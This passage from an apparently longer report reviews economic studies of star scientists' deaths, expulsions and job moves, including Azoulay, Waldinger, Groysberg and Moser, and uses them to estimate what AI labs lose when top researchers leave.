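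Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected something other than ability. They found no simple explanation for Q in career length, decade or collaborators, but couldn't rule out effects of education, employer or field. Their sample also left out people who quit science early. Q is best understood as whatever stays with a successful scientist from paper to paper, including any lasting advantages.

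Those advantages can grow over time. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. Suppose two AI researchers are equally good, and one in ten of each one's experiments succeeds. One has an early success by luck, and her lab gives her twice as many chips. She then runs 20 experiments a year and gets two useful results, while her colleague runs ten and gets one. After ten years she will have a much better record, although her success rate is the same. Her lab could replace her with her colleague and lose little except what she had learned from the extra experiments.

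Differences between university departments could arise in this way. Way and colleagues found that computer science professors published about 2.7 more papers in their first ten years for every ten places their department was higher in a prestige ranking. Better departments may make people more productive, or they may hire people who already are. We can't separate these effects in most careers, because the people who look best early on usually get the best positions.

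### What a lab could know before hiring

Even if a few people end up producing much of a lab's output, the lab may not be able to identify them in advance. Daniel and Todd distinguish the distribution of actual performance from the distribution of predicted performance, which is all an employer has. The first can be heavy-tailed when the second isn't. In a lottery where everyone buys one ticket, a few people end up with most of the winnings, but everyone has the same prospects before the draw.

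Suppose researchers' output is lognormal with σ = 1, so that the top 1% produce 9% of the total. If what a lab knows when hiring explains half the variance in log output, the 1% it predicts will produce the most will produce about 5%. If it explains a quarter, they will produce 3.4%. That is still over three times the average researcher's output per person, so choosing carefully is worthwhile, but the lab will miss many of the people who later seem indispensable.

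In science, researchers' early papers predict their later success to some extent. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from a physicist's first 20 papers and used it to predict the later h-index, a measure that combines numbers of papers and citations. For 71% of physicists with long publication records, the result fell within the range the model predicted. Using the first 50 papers raised this to 81%. Some of this accuracy is to be expected, because the later h-index includes citations to the early papers used to make the prediction.

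Scores in school mathematics contests also predict later research output to some extent. Daniel and Todd cite a study of International Mathematical Olympiad contestants in which each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 4.5% more citations in mathematics later. Ten extra points would mean about 55% more. That is a large difference for a test taken by teenagers to predict, but it is small compared with the differences in AI researchers' pay.

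A strong record is also a useful but imperfect sign of later output. Kwiek reports that in a study of 320,000 scientists in 38 countries, more than half of those in the most productive tenth late in their careers had been in the top tenth earlier. Moves from the bottom tenth to the top tenth occurred in about 0.5% of cases. Results vary over shorter periods. Kwiek and Roszka cite studies in which 66% of top French physicists were still at the top after 12 years, but only 35% of top Italian scientists were after ten.

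Daniel and Todd's *How much do people differ in productivity* (80,000 Hours, 2021) advises employers to invest heavily in selection where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, as it is in research. It says moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make someone's expected output several times higher. If expected output is lognormal with σ = 1, moving from the 80th to the 95th makes it only 2.2 times higher. Daniel and Todd still think predicted performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work, but they call this debatable, and reviewing the evidence made them slightly less confident of it.

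Frontier labs have one advantage over universities because they can ask a candidate's former colleagues what she did on an earlier model, but they have less time to wait for evidence. Estimating Q from a physicist's first six years of work takes 16 years, because the method counts ten years of citations to each paper. The ten-year citation count for the 2017 Transformer paper won't be complete until 2027.

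### What papers show about AI researchers

Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024), in *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, trained machine-learning models to predict which junior AI researchers' scientific impact would rise. They used 46,341 publications by 162,561 authors from 2000 to 2019. The most useful predictors were how many articles a researcher had written, how varied their group's disciplines were, and how much they collaborated.

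The first of these fits badly with the evidence from physics, where the number of papers was the worst predictor of who would win a Nobel Prize. But the two studies cover different outcomes, and an early-career rise in impact is much more common than a Nobel Prize. Well-connected researchers may also rise because better groups invite them to join, and then their connections would predict success without showing who has the best ideas.

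The study may also have missed important work. It searched for publications that mention "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and the title and abstract of the Transformer paper contain none of these terms. The data also end in 2019, before frontier labs had large language models to sell and a strong reason to keep their methods secret.

A lab gains most from a new method while its competitors don't know about it, so the researchers who give it the biggest advantage may publish the least. A researcher who moves from a university to such a lab could do her best work there without publishing it. Papers also leave out most failed experiments and much of the engineering.

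When labs do publish, credit is hard to divide. Kwiek cites a review that identified 32 ways of counting publications, none of them neutral. Suppose 100 people sign a report on a new model. Whole counting gives each of them one paper, and fractional counting gives each a hundredth of a paper. First-author counting gives all the credit to the first person listed, but the list for Google's Gemma 4 is alphabetical and starts with Aagnes. None of these methods shows who made the important decisions.

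Citations to such a report are no better as a measure. Thousands of researchers may cite it because they used the model, and each citation would credit equally the person who designed the training method and the person who tested the model's Portuguese. Citations also don't measure how far the model was ahead of its rivals.

*TasteVal* measured how much compute a researcher's choices save, which is closer to what matters to a lab. A lab could estimate this from its own records by comparing the experiments each person proposed with the gains that followed, adjusting for how many chips each person had. Outsiders don't have those records, and the evidence from papers doesn't show whether output inside frontier labs is as unequal as in physics or much more so.

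## What is lost when a leading scientist dies or is expelled

A lab can't find out how well it can replace a researcher until she has left, and most departures are hard to interpret. Researchers often leave when a project is failing or a team has fallen out, so the team might have done worse even if the researcher had stayed. At other times a lab lets someone go because it has found a stronger replacement. Comparing output before and after the departure exaggerates the loss in the first case and hides it in the second.

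Economists have therefore looked for departures whose causes lie outside research. A biologist's fatal heart attack is unrelated to how productive her collaborators would otherwise have been, and the Nazi government expelled physicists with a Jewish grandparent regardless of how well their departments were doing. If the people left behind then publish less than similar scientists who lost nobody, the loss is probably the reason.

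### 112 sudden deaths

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Each had unusually large grants, many citations or patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences, or a major award for younger researchers. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The economists used obituaries to find the causes of death and excluded 136 scientists whose colleagues could have anticipated the death and might already have begun to adjust. The remaining 112 had published about 140 papers each.

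The stars had 5,267 collaborators on the faculties of American medical schools, or 47 each on average. For 5,064 of them, Azoulay and his colleagues found a control, meaning a scientist who had worked with a star who was still alive. Each control matched the bereaved collaborator in career age, past output, and how often and how recently the two had written with their stars. The estimate is then a difference between two differences:

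effect = (bereaved after − bereaved before) − (controls after − controls before)

Subtracting the controls' change removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the slowdown that comes with age. The researchers estimated the effect on a logarithmic scale, where a coefficient β corresponds to a percentage change of e^β − 1. They counted each person's papers per year, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles are cited more.

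The collaborators' output fell by 8.2% (a coefficient of −0.086), though the standard error suggests the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 13%. Part of the fall was in papers the star would have helped to write, but output written without the star also fell, by 5.3%.

The collaborators never recovered. Their losses grew each year and became statistically significant only three or four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues suggest the delay arose because it took time to use up the star's last ideas and because existing grants kept laboratories going. Losses caused by grief would more likely have come early and then faded. As a check, Azoulay's team also gave the controls made-up bereavement dates and found no effect.

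### Lost ideas or lost connections

A star scientist might make her collaborators more productive by giving them ideas or by knowing the people who hand out grants. If she helped mainly through her connections, losing her may do little harm to science as a whole, because the grants her collaborators no longer get can go to other scientists.

Connections do not seem to have been the main benefit of working with a star. Collaborators did not suffer most when the star sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, or had written papers with people who sat on one. Losses were also not significantly larger after the deaths of stars who linked many otherwise separate scientists, or among people the star had trained.

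The losses did vary with the closeness of the collaborator's topics to the star's, measured by shared subject keywords, and with how often other scientists had cited the star. The coefficients imply these changes in output:

| Collaborators | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Topics closest to the star's (top quarter) | −17% |
| Other topics | −6.5% |
| Star in the most cited quarter of elite scientists | −11% |
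| Less cited star | −3.3% |
| Star in the best funded quarter | −9% |
| Less well funded star | −7% |

The text of *Superstar Extinction* gives a figure of 12.2% for the closest topics, but the two coefficients for that group add up to 17%. Being in the most cited quarter made a much bigger difference than being in the best funded quarter, which is the main reason Azoulay and his colleagues favour lost ideas over lost connections as the explanation.

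Interrupted joint projects probably don't explain most of the loss. The average pair had last published together nine years before the star's death, so most had no project to interrupt. Collaborators with ten or more joint papers lost only slightly more than those with one or two, and they partly made up for it by writing more with others.

The evidence for lost ideas is thin in places. With only 112 deaths, the difference by topic is on the edge of statistical significance, and the difference by citations falls just short of it. The study also couldn't test whether stars recommended their collaborators' work to journal editors. One small group of collaborators seems to have lost nothing. On every paper they had written with the star, both names were in the middle of the author list. They probably had little personal contact with the star, so reading a star's papers may not be enough to benefit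 from her ideas.

### The sum over 47 collaborators

A loss of 5 to 8% is small for one person, but a star had 47 collaborators. Azoulay and his colleagues don't add up the losses, though a rough sum is easy:

47 × 5.3% = 2.5 and 47 × 8.2% = 3.9

When a star died, the collaborators together lost about as much output each year as two and a half to four average collaborators produce. The stars had published about 1.6 times as many papers as their collaborators. On these figures, science lost more from the drop in the collaborators' output than from the loss of the star's own papers.

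The sum is probably too high, because a paper that two of the 47 would have written together counts twice. The calculation also assumes all 47 are average, and it compares output weighted by journal with a simple count of papers. But even half the total would be a large addition to what a star produces directly, and it wouldn't appear in her own publication record.

Very little of this loss fell on the star's employer. Only 12% of the collaborators, about six per star, worked at the same institution. At 8% each, together they lost about half of one collaborator's output. The other 41 worked elsewhere, so a university that judged the star's value by the effect on its own staff would have missed most of the spillover.

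### Newcomers to a dead star's field

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to research on a star scientist's topics after the star died, including research by other people. It covers 452 elite life scientists who died while still active, including some who died after a long illness. For each paper from the five years before death that listed the star as last author, the position of the head of the laboratory, software found other papers with similar words and keywords. For example, it found 72 papers related to a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of the biologist Ira Herskowitz.

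Each such set of papers counted as a subfield. The economists compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. They excluded the stars' own papers. After a death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by 5.2%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

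Collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers, so a large fall in their output and a modest rise in other scientists' output can add up to a gain. Out of every 100 papers, the collaborators' 11 became about 9 and the other scientists' 89 became about 97, for a total of 105 or so. These figures exclude the papers the star would have written, so the subfield's real gain was smaller, and its number of papers may not have risen at all.

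The new work was unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most cited 1% in medicine and biology rose by 38%, and the number between the 75th and 95th percentiles rose by 13%. The number in the least cited quarter did not increase.

Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had hardly worked in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers took up its central questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose 14%, while the number that did cite it stayed about the same.

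Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away while the star was alive because they preferred not to compete with a famous scientist on her own subject. Few stars were in a position to keep them out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH grant panel and another three had edited journals. In line with this explanation, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star in the more cited half, and by a statistically insignificant 4% after other deaths. There also seem to have been fewer newcomers where the star's collaborators still held influential positions, although many of these comparisons are uncertain.

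In the working-paper version of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2015), the same economists call it "quite unlikely" that stars do more harm than good, given how much they achieve. But they complain that leading scientists keep their dominant positions "a bit too long". Many of the newcomers later became stars themselves.

### Is a lab more like the circle or the field?

A leading scientist's death can hurt her close collaborators and still help her field, because the field includes people who had been waiting for an opening. An AI lab has some features of a group of collaborators and some of a field.

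The people who work on a star's projects, like collaborators, share her methods and often her unpublished results. If she was their main source of ideas, they will probably produce less after she leaves. But a lab of a thousand researchers also contains people who wanted to try something else and couldn't get the chips. Her departure creates an opening for them, much as a biologist's death does for newcomers to the field. If her preferred approach took up a third of the lab's experiments and was no longer the best one, the lab might even improve.

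A lab's lead also depends on where the newcomers work. In biology they publish, so the dead scientist's collaborators can read the results and build on them. If the people who take over an AI researcher's subject work for a rival, her former lab may not find out what they have learned until the rival releases a model. Her lab would then fall further behind even as the field advanced.

### Expulsions from German universities

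In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed people of Jewish descent and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost about 15% of their researchers. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) reports losses of 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody.

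This let Fabian Waldinger compare departments that had suffered very different losses for reasons unrelated to their research. He collected the publications of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938, and asked whether the scientists who stayed published less if they had lost many good colleagues.

Scientists whose departments lost colleagues to expulsion did no worse, and neither did theoretical physicists who lost other theoretical physicists in the same department. The published version of the study, *Peer effects in science* (2011), confirms that even very good scientists had no effect on the productivity of colleagues at their own university. Similarly, when American star scientists died, the productivity of collaborators at the same institution fell no more than that of collaborators elsewhere.

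Evidence about the most famous physicists slightly more strongly supports the idea that stars help the people around them. Waldinger describes a study by Bruce Weinberg, who found that physics Nobel laureates benefited mildly from having other laureates nearby. But laureates choose where they work, and Waldinger doubts that the study fully separates the effect of good colleagues from the tendency of good physicists to go to the same places.

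The 2009 draft also reported that physicists who lost a co-author of average quality became about 13% less productive, and chemists 16.5% less productive. The loss was greater if the co-author was better than average. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers to study. The abstract of the published version reports only the result about local colleagues, so the co-author figures deserve less weight.

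The effect Waldinger found came entirely from pairs who had written together in the four years before the dismissal. According to Onozuka's (2012) Japanese summary of the published article, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, joint work between the expelled scientists and those who stayed almost stopped. A chemist who loses a regular co-author loses their joint papers first, even if he works just as well alone. Waldinger recognised this problem and also reported evidence of a real spillover. Still, an effect limited to recent co-authors looks more like the result of breaking up teams than the slow loss of ideas that Azoulay and his colleagues found among American biologists.

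### What students lost

Doctoral students depended on their departments much more than professors did. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed people who earned doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938, some of whom had careers that lasted into the 1980s. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations and used the dismissals to study how a drop in quality affected students.

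Studying in a department one standard deviation better raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of 11 per student. Students who lost good teachers in 1933 therefore did worse for decades, while the professors who remained did no worse than before.

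Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that this is because established scientists have professional networks outside their university, whereas students don't yet. German professors discussed their work by letter with colleagues in other cities, so after losing a colleague at their own university, they still had most of the people they discussed it with.

Secrecy may make senior AI researchers as dependent on their immediate colleagues as the students were. Someone at a frontier lab can't ask a friend at a rival why a training run became unstable. Nearly everyone she can discuss current work with has the same employer, so losing a good colleague could hurt her more than it would have hurt a German professor. It could also hurt junior staff who are learning from that colleague, although that damage would show up in models several years away rather than in the next release.

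### Scientists and buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings and equipment, using the dismissals as a shock to universities' staff and Allied bombing in the Second World War as a shock to their facilities. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings and equipment. Only the dismissals had a lasting effect on output.

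This result is consistent with the absence of local spillovers. If a department has two stars who write three papers each and eight others who write one each, losing the stars cuts its output from 14 papers to eight, even though the others work as before. The department recovers only if it can hire two equally good people, and after 1933 most of the vacant posts stayed empty for years.

Waldinger finds that losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others, because stars attract other successful scientists. Once a star is gone, the next good candidate may go somewhere else. A star can therefore be worth more to a university than her own papers, even if she makes none of her colleagues more productive.

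Researchers are not necessarily worth four times as much as chips, because a mathematician in 1940 could work with pen and paper, whereas a lab that loses a tenth of its chips has to cancel experiments the same day. The comparison also ignores price, and a tenth of a frontier lab's computing power costs billions of dollars.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler, in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*, find that scientists who lose their physical research materials and equipment publish substantially less, and their work has less impact. Losing specific materials they had processed themselves does the most harm. The closest equivalents at an AI lab are its cleaned data, private tests and saved models, all of which it can copy to another building. Chips are expensive, but a replacement of the same type works as well as the old one.

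### Deaths of ordinary inventors

*Superstar Extinction* found that the deaths of less cited stars did little harm, and so predicted that the deaths of "humdrum" co-authors wouldn't have effects of similar size. Research on inventors suggests otherwise.

Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American tax and patent records to study inventors who died prematurely, who were typical rather than elite inventors. Eight years after a death, the inventor's former co-inventors had about 15% fewer citation-weighted patents and earned about 4% less than similar inventors who hadn't lost a co-inventor.

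The losses were concentrated in close-knit teams. Jaravel and his colleagues attribute them to the loss of team-specific capital, much of which comes from experience. An inventor who has spent ten years learning how to divide up problems with a partner can't quickly learn to do so with someone new, however able. Disruption at the firm and the loss of a more accomplished partner were not the main causes.

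The 15% can't be compared directly with the 8% for biologists' collaborators. Patents are rarer than papers, and inventors who had often patented together may have lost more joint work than scientists who had last published together nine years earlier. Proving that someone was a star would also require comparing the loss after they left, however large, with the loss after an ordinary colleague leaves.

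Reputation can also be a poor guide because it may not reflect how much a scientist helps colleagues. Waldinger cites work by Alexander Oettl, who found large losses among co-authors after the deaths of very productive scientists and also after the deaths of those whom colleagues considered very helpful. A lab that ranks researchers by their own results could overlook someone who improves the results of others.

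### From universities to AI labs

Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results on newcomers should not be applied to "big science", where expensive equipment concentrates a field in a few large teams. Their example is particle physics, but frontier AI fits the description. A biologist needs a grant and an ordinary laboratory to enter a subfield whose leading scientist has died, while an outsider to frontier AI has to join one of a few companies or raise billions of dollars.

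The number of people a star influences matters at least as much as the effect on each of them. If a star with 47 collaborators left a lab of 1,000 researchers and each collaborator became 8.2% less productive, the lab's total output would fall by 0.4%. Over a year, the lab would lose a day or two of progress on the ECI. If every researcher at the lab became 8.2% less productive, it would lose 1.1 points, or about a month of progress. Five such departures would lower its score by nearly five points if their effects multiplied, as much as the lead that Claude Fable 5.2 opened in November 2026.

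These estimates leave out the star's own work and assume that capability falls in proportion to the number of papers lost. The larger estimates also assume that one person's ideas affect a thousand people as strongly as they affect co-authors. This probably overstates most researchers' influence, since biologists who had little contact with the star lost nothing. The assumption is more plausible for someone who decides which experiments the whole lab runs, which no biologist could do for 47 collaborators in different laboratories.

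The losses among biologists also took three or four years to become clear, whereas leads in AI usually last a few months. AI projects are shorter, so an AI lab would probably run out of a star's last ideas sooner than a biology laboratory does. But it would also have more ways to respond, because a company can move people and chips to another project within days and offer its competitors' staff more money. German universities couldn't fill most of their vacant posts, and a biologist can't order a colleague to take over a dead friend's research.

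A scientist's death also deprives everyone of her knowledge, whereas an AI researcher who resigns may take hers to a rival. If she does, both her old lab's loss and the rival's gain change the lead.

None of these studies can measure the effect of losing the very best people. The stars they studied came from the top 5% of American life scientists, and a frontier lab may recruit nearly all its researchers from an equally select group. Deaths among the top dozen people in a field are too rare to yield a reliable average. The 11% loss after the deaths of the most cited stars suggests that the effect is larger for more eminent scientists, but it can't show whether losing a single AI researcher could have ten times that effect.

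Waldinger's finding about recruitment may apply to AI better than the estimates of spillovers do. AI researchers also care about who they work with, and they can change employers more easily than German professors could. If two or three good researchers turn down a lab because someone they admired has left, the lab also loses the work they would have done there, and a rival may get it.

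## What moves with a researcher who changes employer

A researcher who resigns, unlike one who dies, may take her skills to a rival. The rival's gain depends on the portability of her performance, meaning how much of what she achieved at her old lab she can repeat at the new one.

Suppose lab A is two points ahead of lab B on the ECI, and each would gain 14 points over the next year. A star with a replacement value of 10% then moves from A to B, so A gains 1.4 points less. If her performance is fully portable, B gains 1.4 points more.

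| Portability | A's gain | B's gain | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12.6 | 15.4 | B ahead by 0.8 |
| Half | 12.6 | 14.7 | B ahead by 0.1 |
| None | 12.6 | 14.0 | A ahead by 0.6 |

The gap changes by 1.4 points, or about five weeks of progress, if nothing is portable, and by 2.8 points, or about ten weeks, if everything is. So even if B expected her to achieve nothing, it might hire her to take her away from A. But a replacement value of 10% is very high for one person. If hers were 1%, A would still be at least 1.7 points ahead in all three cases.

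The table leaves out A's secret methods, which she could pass on to B although A would still have them.

### Analysts who changed banks

The best-known evidence on what workers take with them to a new employer comes from Wall Street stock analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) studied 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The stars were analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked among the best in their industry, based on votes by money managers who used their research. The magazine ranked fewer than 5% of analysts.

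Analysts should be able to change banks easily. Most worked in the New York area, and those who moved usually covered the same industry for the same clients. 85% of the people interviewed on Wall Street believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

Star analysts' performance fell by about 20% on average after a move and had not recovered five years later. The fall was largest for the quarter of movers who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. One of these analysts spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill Lynch could have obtained in less than an hour. More than half of the moves were between banks with similar resources, and those analysts did worse for two years before catching up with stars who had stayed. Among the 18% who moved from a small bank to a big one, performance often didn't fall, but it didn't improve either.

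Analysts who brought colleagues with them did better than those who moved alone. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper from the same research, found no significant decline in the performance of stars who moved with teammates, in the short or long term. This fits the idea of team-specific capital, because a group that moves together keeps its working habits. But banks may have been more willing to hire a whole team when the star's prospects were unusually good, which could also explain the result. Some group moves also failed. After the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 colleagues to County NatWest, and most of the stars left within two years because they couldn't rebuild their business there.

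The rankings may exaggerate how much ability analysts lost when they moved. A bank's salespeople promoted its analysts' work to the money managers who voted, so an analyst who moved to a bank with a weaker sales force could have lost votes without doing worse research. Stars may also have moved when their reputations were at their highest, and the ranking of an analyst already in first place could not have improved after a move.

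Even so, a 20% fall would matter a lot if stars are only slightly better than the next-best people. In the earlier example of superstar pay, a star raised a lab's earnings by 1.2% and a very good researcher by 1.0%. If the star's contribution fell by a fifth after she moved, to 0.96%, her new lab would have paid $40 million extra for someone who contributed less than the researcher it could have hired for $400,000.

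Investors seem to have had similar doubts about the banks' new hires. When a bank announced that it had hired a star, its share price fell by 0.74% on average, which cost shareholders about $24 million. Star analysts earned $2 million to $5 million a year at the time. Groysberg and colleagues suggest that investors took one such hire as a sign that the bank would overpay many others. About 36% of the stars left their new bank within three years, and another 29% left in the two years after that.

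A star's performance after a move also depends on what she was hired to do. Groysberg and Lee (2009), in *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, compared analysts hired to start a new activity at a bank with analysts hired to join an existing one. Performance fell in both groups, but only those who started something new did worse over the long run. If AI researchers are similar, a star will be worth more to a lab that already has a working team in her area than to a company that hires her to build one.

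### Surgeons at two hospitals

When someone changes employer, her age, motivation and luck may change too. In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2003) largely avoided this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals during the same period. They used records of more than 38,000 bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital, while the nurses, technicians and anaesthetists usually worked at only one.

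Huckman and Pisano estimated how a patient's risk of dying in hospital depended on how many bypass operations the surgeon had performed in the previous quarter, there and elsewhere. In simplified form:

log-odds of death = β₁ × operations here + β₂ × operations elsewhere + controls

The controls included the patient's illness and the surgeon's and hospital's earlier results. If practice were fully portable, β₁ and β₂ would be equal. In the simplest estimate, one standard deviation more practice at the same hospital cut the risk of death by 0.34 percentage points, from an average of 1.8%. The same increase in practice at other hospitals cut it by 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

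A surgeon's general ability goes with her to every hospital where she works, but the comparison is only about the benefit of three months' recent practice. Surgeons with good results across all their hospitals continued to get good results. Huckman and Pisano estimate that an average surgeon who did 60% of her operations at one hospital and 40% at another could reduce her patients' death rate from 3.0% to about 2.7% by doing them all at the first. That would move her only from the 50th percentile of surgeons to the 43rd, where lower means fewer deaths.

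Surgeons may do better where they operate often because they know the staff and equipment, or because a hospital gives its busiest surgeons the best nurses. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by accounting for each surgeon's share of the hospital's operations. The benefit of practice at the same hospital hardly changed, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from the benefit of practice elsewhere. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), calls the evidence for the familiarity explanation preliminary.

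Newer evidence also suggests that familiarity matters. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, used American insurance records for two heart procedures to measure how often the doctor performing the procedure had worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14%.

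An AI researcher can negotiate for chips before she joins a new lab, much as an influential surgeon can ask for the best nurses. But she will need time to become familiar with the lab's code and her new colleagues, and until then she may be slow to find out why a training run failed.

### What a star does for a new department

A star can also help her new employer by making other people there more productive or by attracting better ones. In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) looked for both effects in 140 North American evolutionary biology departments between 1980 and 2008. They defined a star as someone whose published papers, weighted by citations, put them in the top 10% of scientists. Of the 140 departments, 106 hired a star during the period. The economists compared each department's output before and after its first star arrived with the output of departments that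 hadn't yet hired one or never did.

After a star arrived, output per scientist rose by 46%, not counting the star's own papers. The scientists who were already there became no more productive on average. The increase came mainly from later recruits, whose records when they joined were 64% better than those of earlier recruits.

The average includes a large effect on a few people. About 9% of the existing scientists had already cited the star's work, and their output roughly doubled, largely through papers they wrote with the star. The others' output fell by about 16%, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that money and posts may have moved from other subjects to the star's.

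A department might hire a star because it is already improving, or because a donor has just given it money. Agrawal and his colleagues found no unusual growth before the star arrived, and no increase afterwards in developmental biology at the same universities. But a university that had decided to invest only in evolutionary biology could produce the same pattern, and the economists are cautious about calling the effect causal.

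Their results for the best departments are the most relevant to frontier labs. Outside the top 25, the coefficients imply that a star's arrival raised output by about 76%. Inside the top 25, total output didn't change, and the output of scientists already there fell by almost half. The estimate of that fall comes from at most 25 departments and has a wide margin of error. But a leading department can probably recruit good people without a star, so it has less to gain from one, and the same is likely true of a leading lab. A company trying to join the leaders could gain much more from a famous recruit.

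A department that loses a star produces less and then attracts weaker recruits, so the star's move partly shifts good recruits from one department to another without adding to their total number.

### Chemists and mathematicians who emigrated

Scientists who emigrate can bring knowledge that few people in their new country have. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) tests the effect of such knowledge by studying chemists who went to the United States after the Nazi government drove them out. Of the 93 chemists whom German and Austrian universities dismissed, 26 became professionally active in the United States.

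The economists sorted US patents into 166 technical fields in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented. The émigrés had patents in 60 of these fields. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% more in those 60 fields than in the other 106.

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, or anti-Semitism might have kept them out of the most promising ones. So Moser and her colleagues used the fields the dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, when they couldn't have been planning careers in America. This gave an estimated increase of 71%. The result held in most other checks, although it shrank when they allowed for each field's earlier growth.

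The increase came almost entirely from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields, rather than from established American inventors in these fields becoming more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s, so the knowledge took years to spread.

Soviet mathematicians had a different effect on their American colleagues. For decades the two groups had little contact and specialised in different subjects. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but for every American paper on integral equations there were 1.4 Soviet ones, compared with only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to the NBER (2012), an American economic research organisation.

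In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared Americans whose work overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose work didn't. Americans in the overlapping subjects became less productive and less likely to write a very influential paper, and more of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The Soviet émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students of Americans in the overlapping subjects lost more than the émigrés' students gained. The émigrés' total output was about equal to the fall in the Americans' output.

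Borjas and Doran attribute the losses to competition for a limited number of university posts and limited space in journals. Inventors don't compete this way, since one chemist's patent doesn't use up a slot another needs. AI researchers compete for chips, because a lab has a fixed number at any time. If a new star gets a tenth of them, her colleagues must give up a tenth of their experiments, and the lab gains only if her experiments are more useful than the ones they gave up. The lab can avoid this by buying more chips when it hires her, but then part of the improvement will be due to the chips.

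Soviet mathematics also resembles a secretive lab because outsiders had seen little of the newcomers' work. Yet the new ideas did not greatly increase the total output of mathematics. A lab that hires from a rival might gain more, even if the field as a whole produces no more than before, because the lab needs only the few ideas that improve its next model.

### Companies that formed around stars

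Zucker, Darby and Brewer found in *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* that the best predictor of where and when American biotechnology firms began between 1976 and 1989 was the presence of leading scientists, especially the number of stars in an area. NBER's *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* counts 327 stars worldwide, defined as scientists who reported more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries by 1990 or wrote at least 20 articles about such discoveries.

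The stars' effect was separate from that of a great university nearby. Money seems to have mattered less, since firms were less likely to start in areas with more venture capital companies after accounting for the scientists. Zucker and colleagues conclude that stars were the scarce resource, at least at first, and that they tended to stay where they were. But the definition of a star includes work up to 1990, so some scientists may have become stars partly because a local firm helped them.

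*Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, another paper from this research, argues that scientists at the new companies had to work alongside stars in the laboratory, not just read their papers. In the early years stars guarded their ideas and mostly collaborated within their own institutions. Their knowledge was extraordinarily valuable for some 10 to 15 years after the 1973 discovery that founded the industry, while few others had mastered the new techniques.

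Part of a star scientist's value in early biotechnology therefore came from being early, and that part faded as more people learned the same methods. The same happens in AI, but probably faster. Money played a small role in early biotechnology, but it matters more in frontier AI because stars need so many chips to test their ideas.

### Professors who joined AI companies

The most careful research on job moves in AI is about professors. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied those who left American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities they left later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors were tenured, worked at top universities or specialized in deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's language models.

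The evidence made it unlikely that problems with a whole university or city explained what happened after professors left. According to Gofman and Jin, the most likely explanation is that students learned less about AI. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, which describes the first draft of their paper, says the effect was greater for doctoral students than for others, and strongest among students who enrolled after the professor had left. That fits their explanation, because students who enrolled later never had a chance to learn from the professor.

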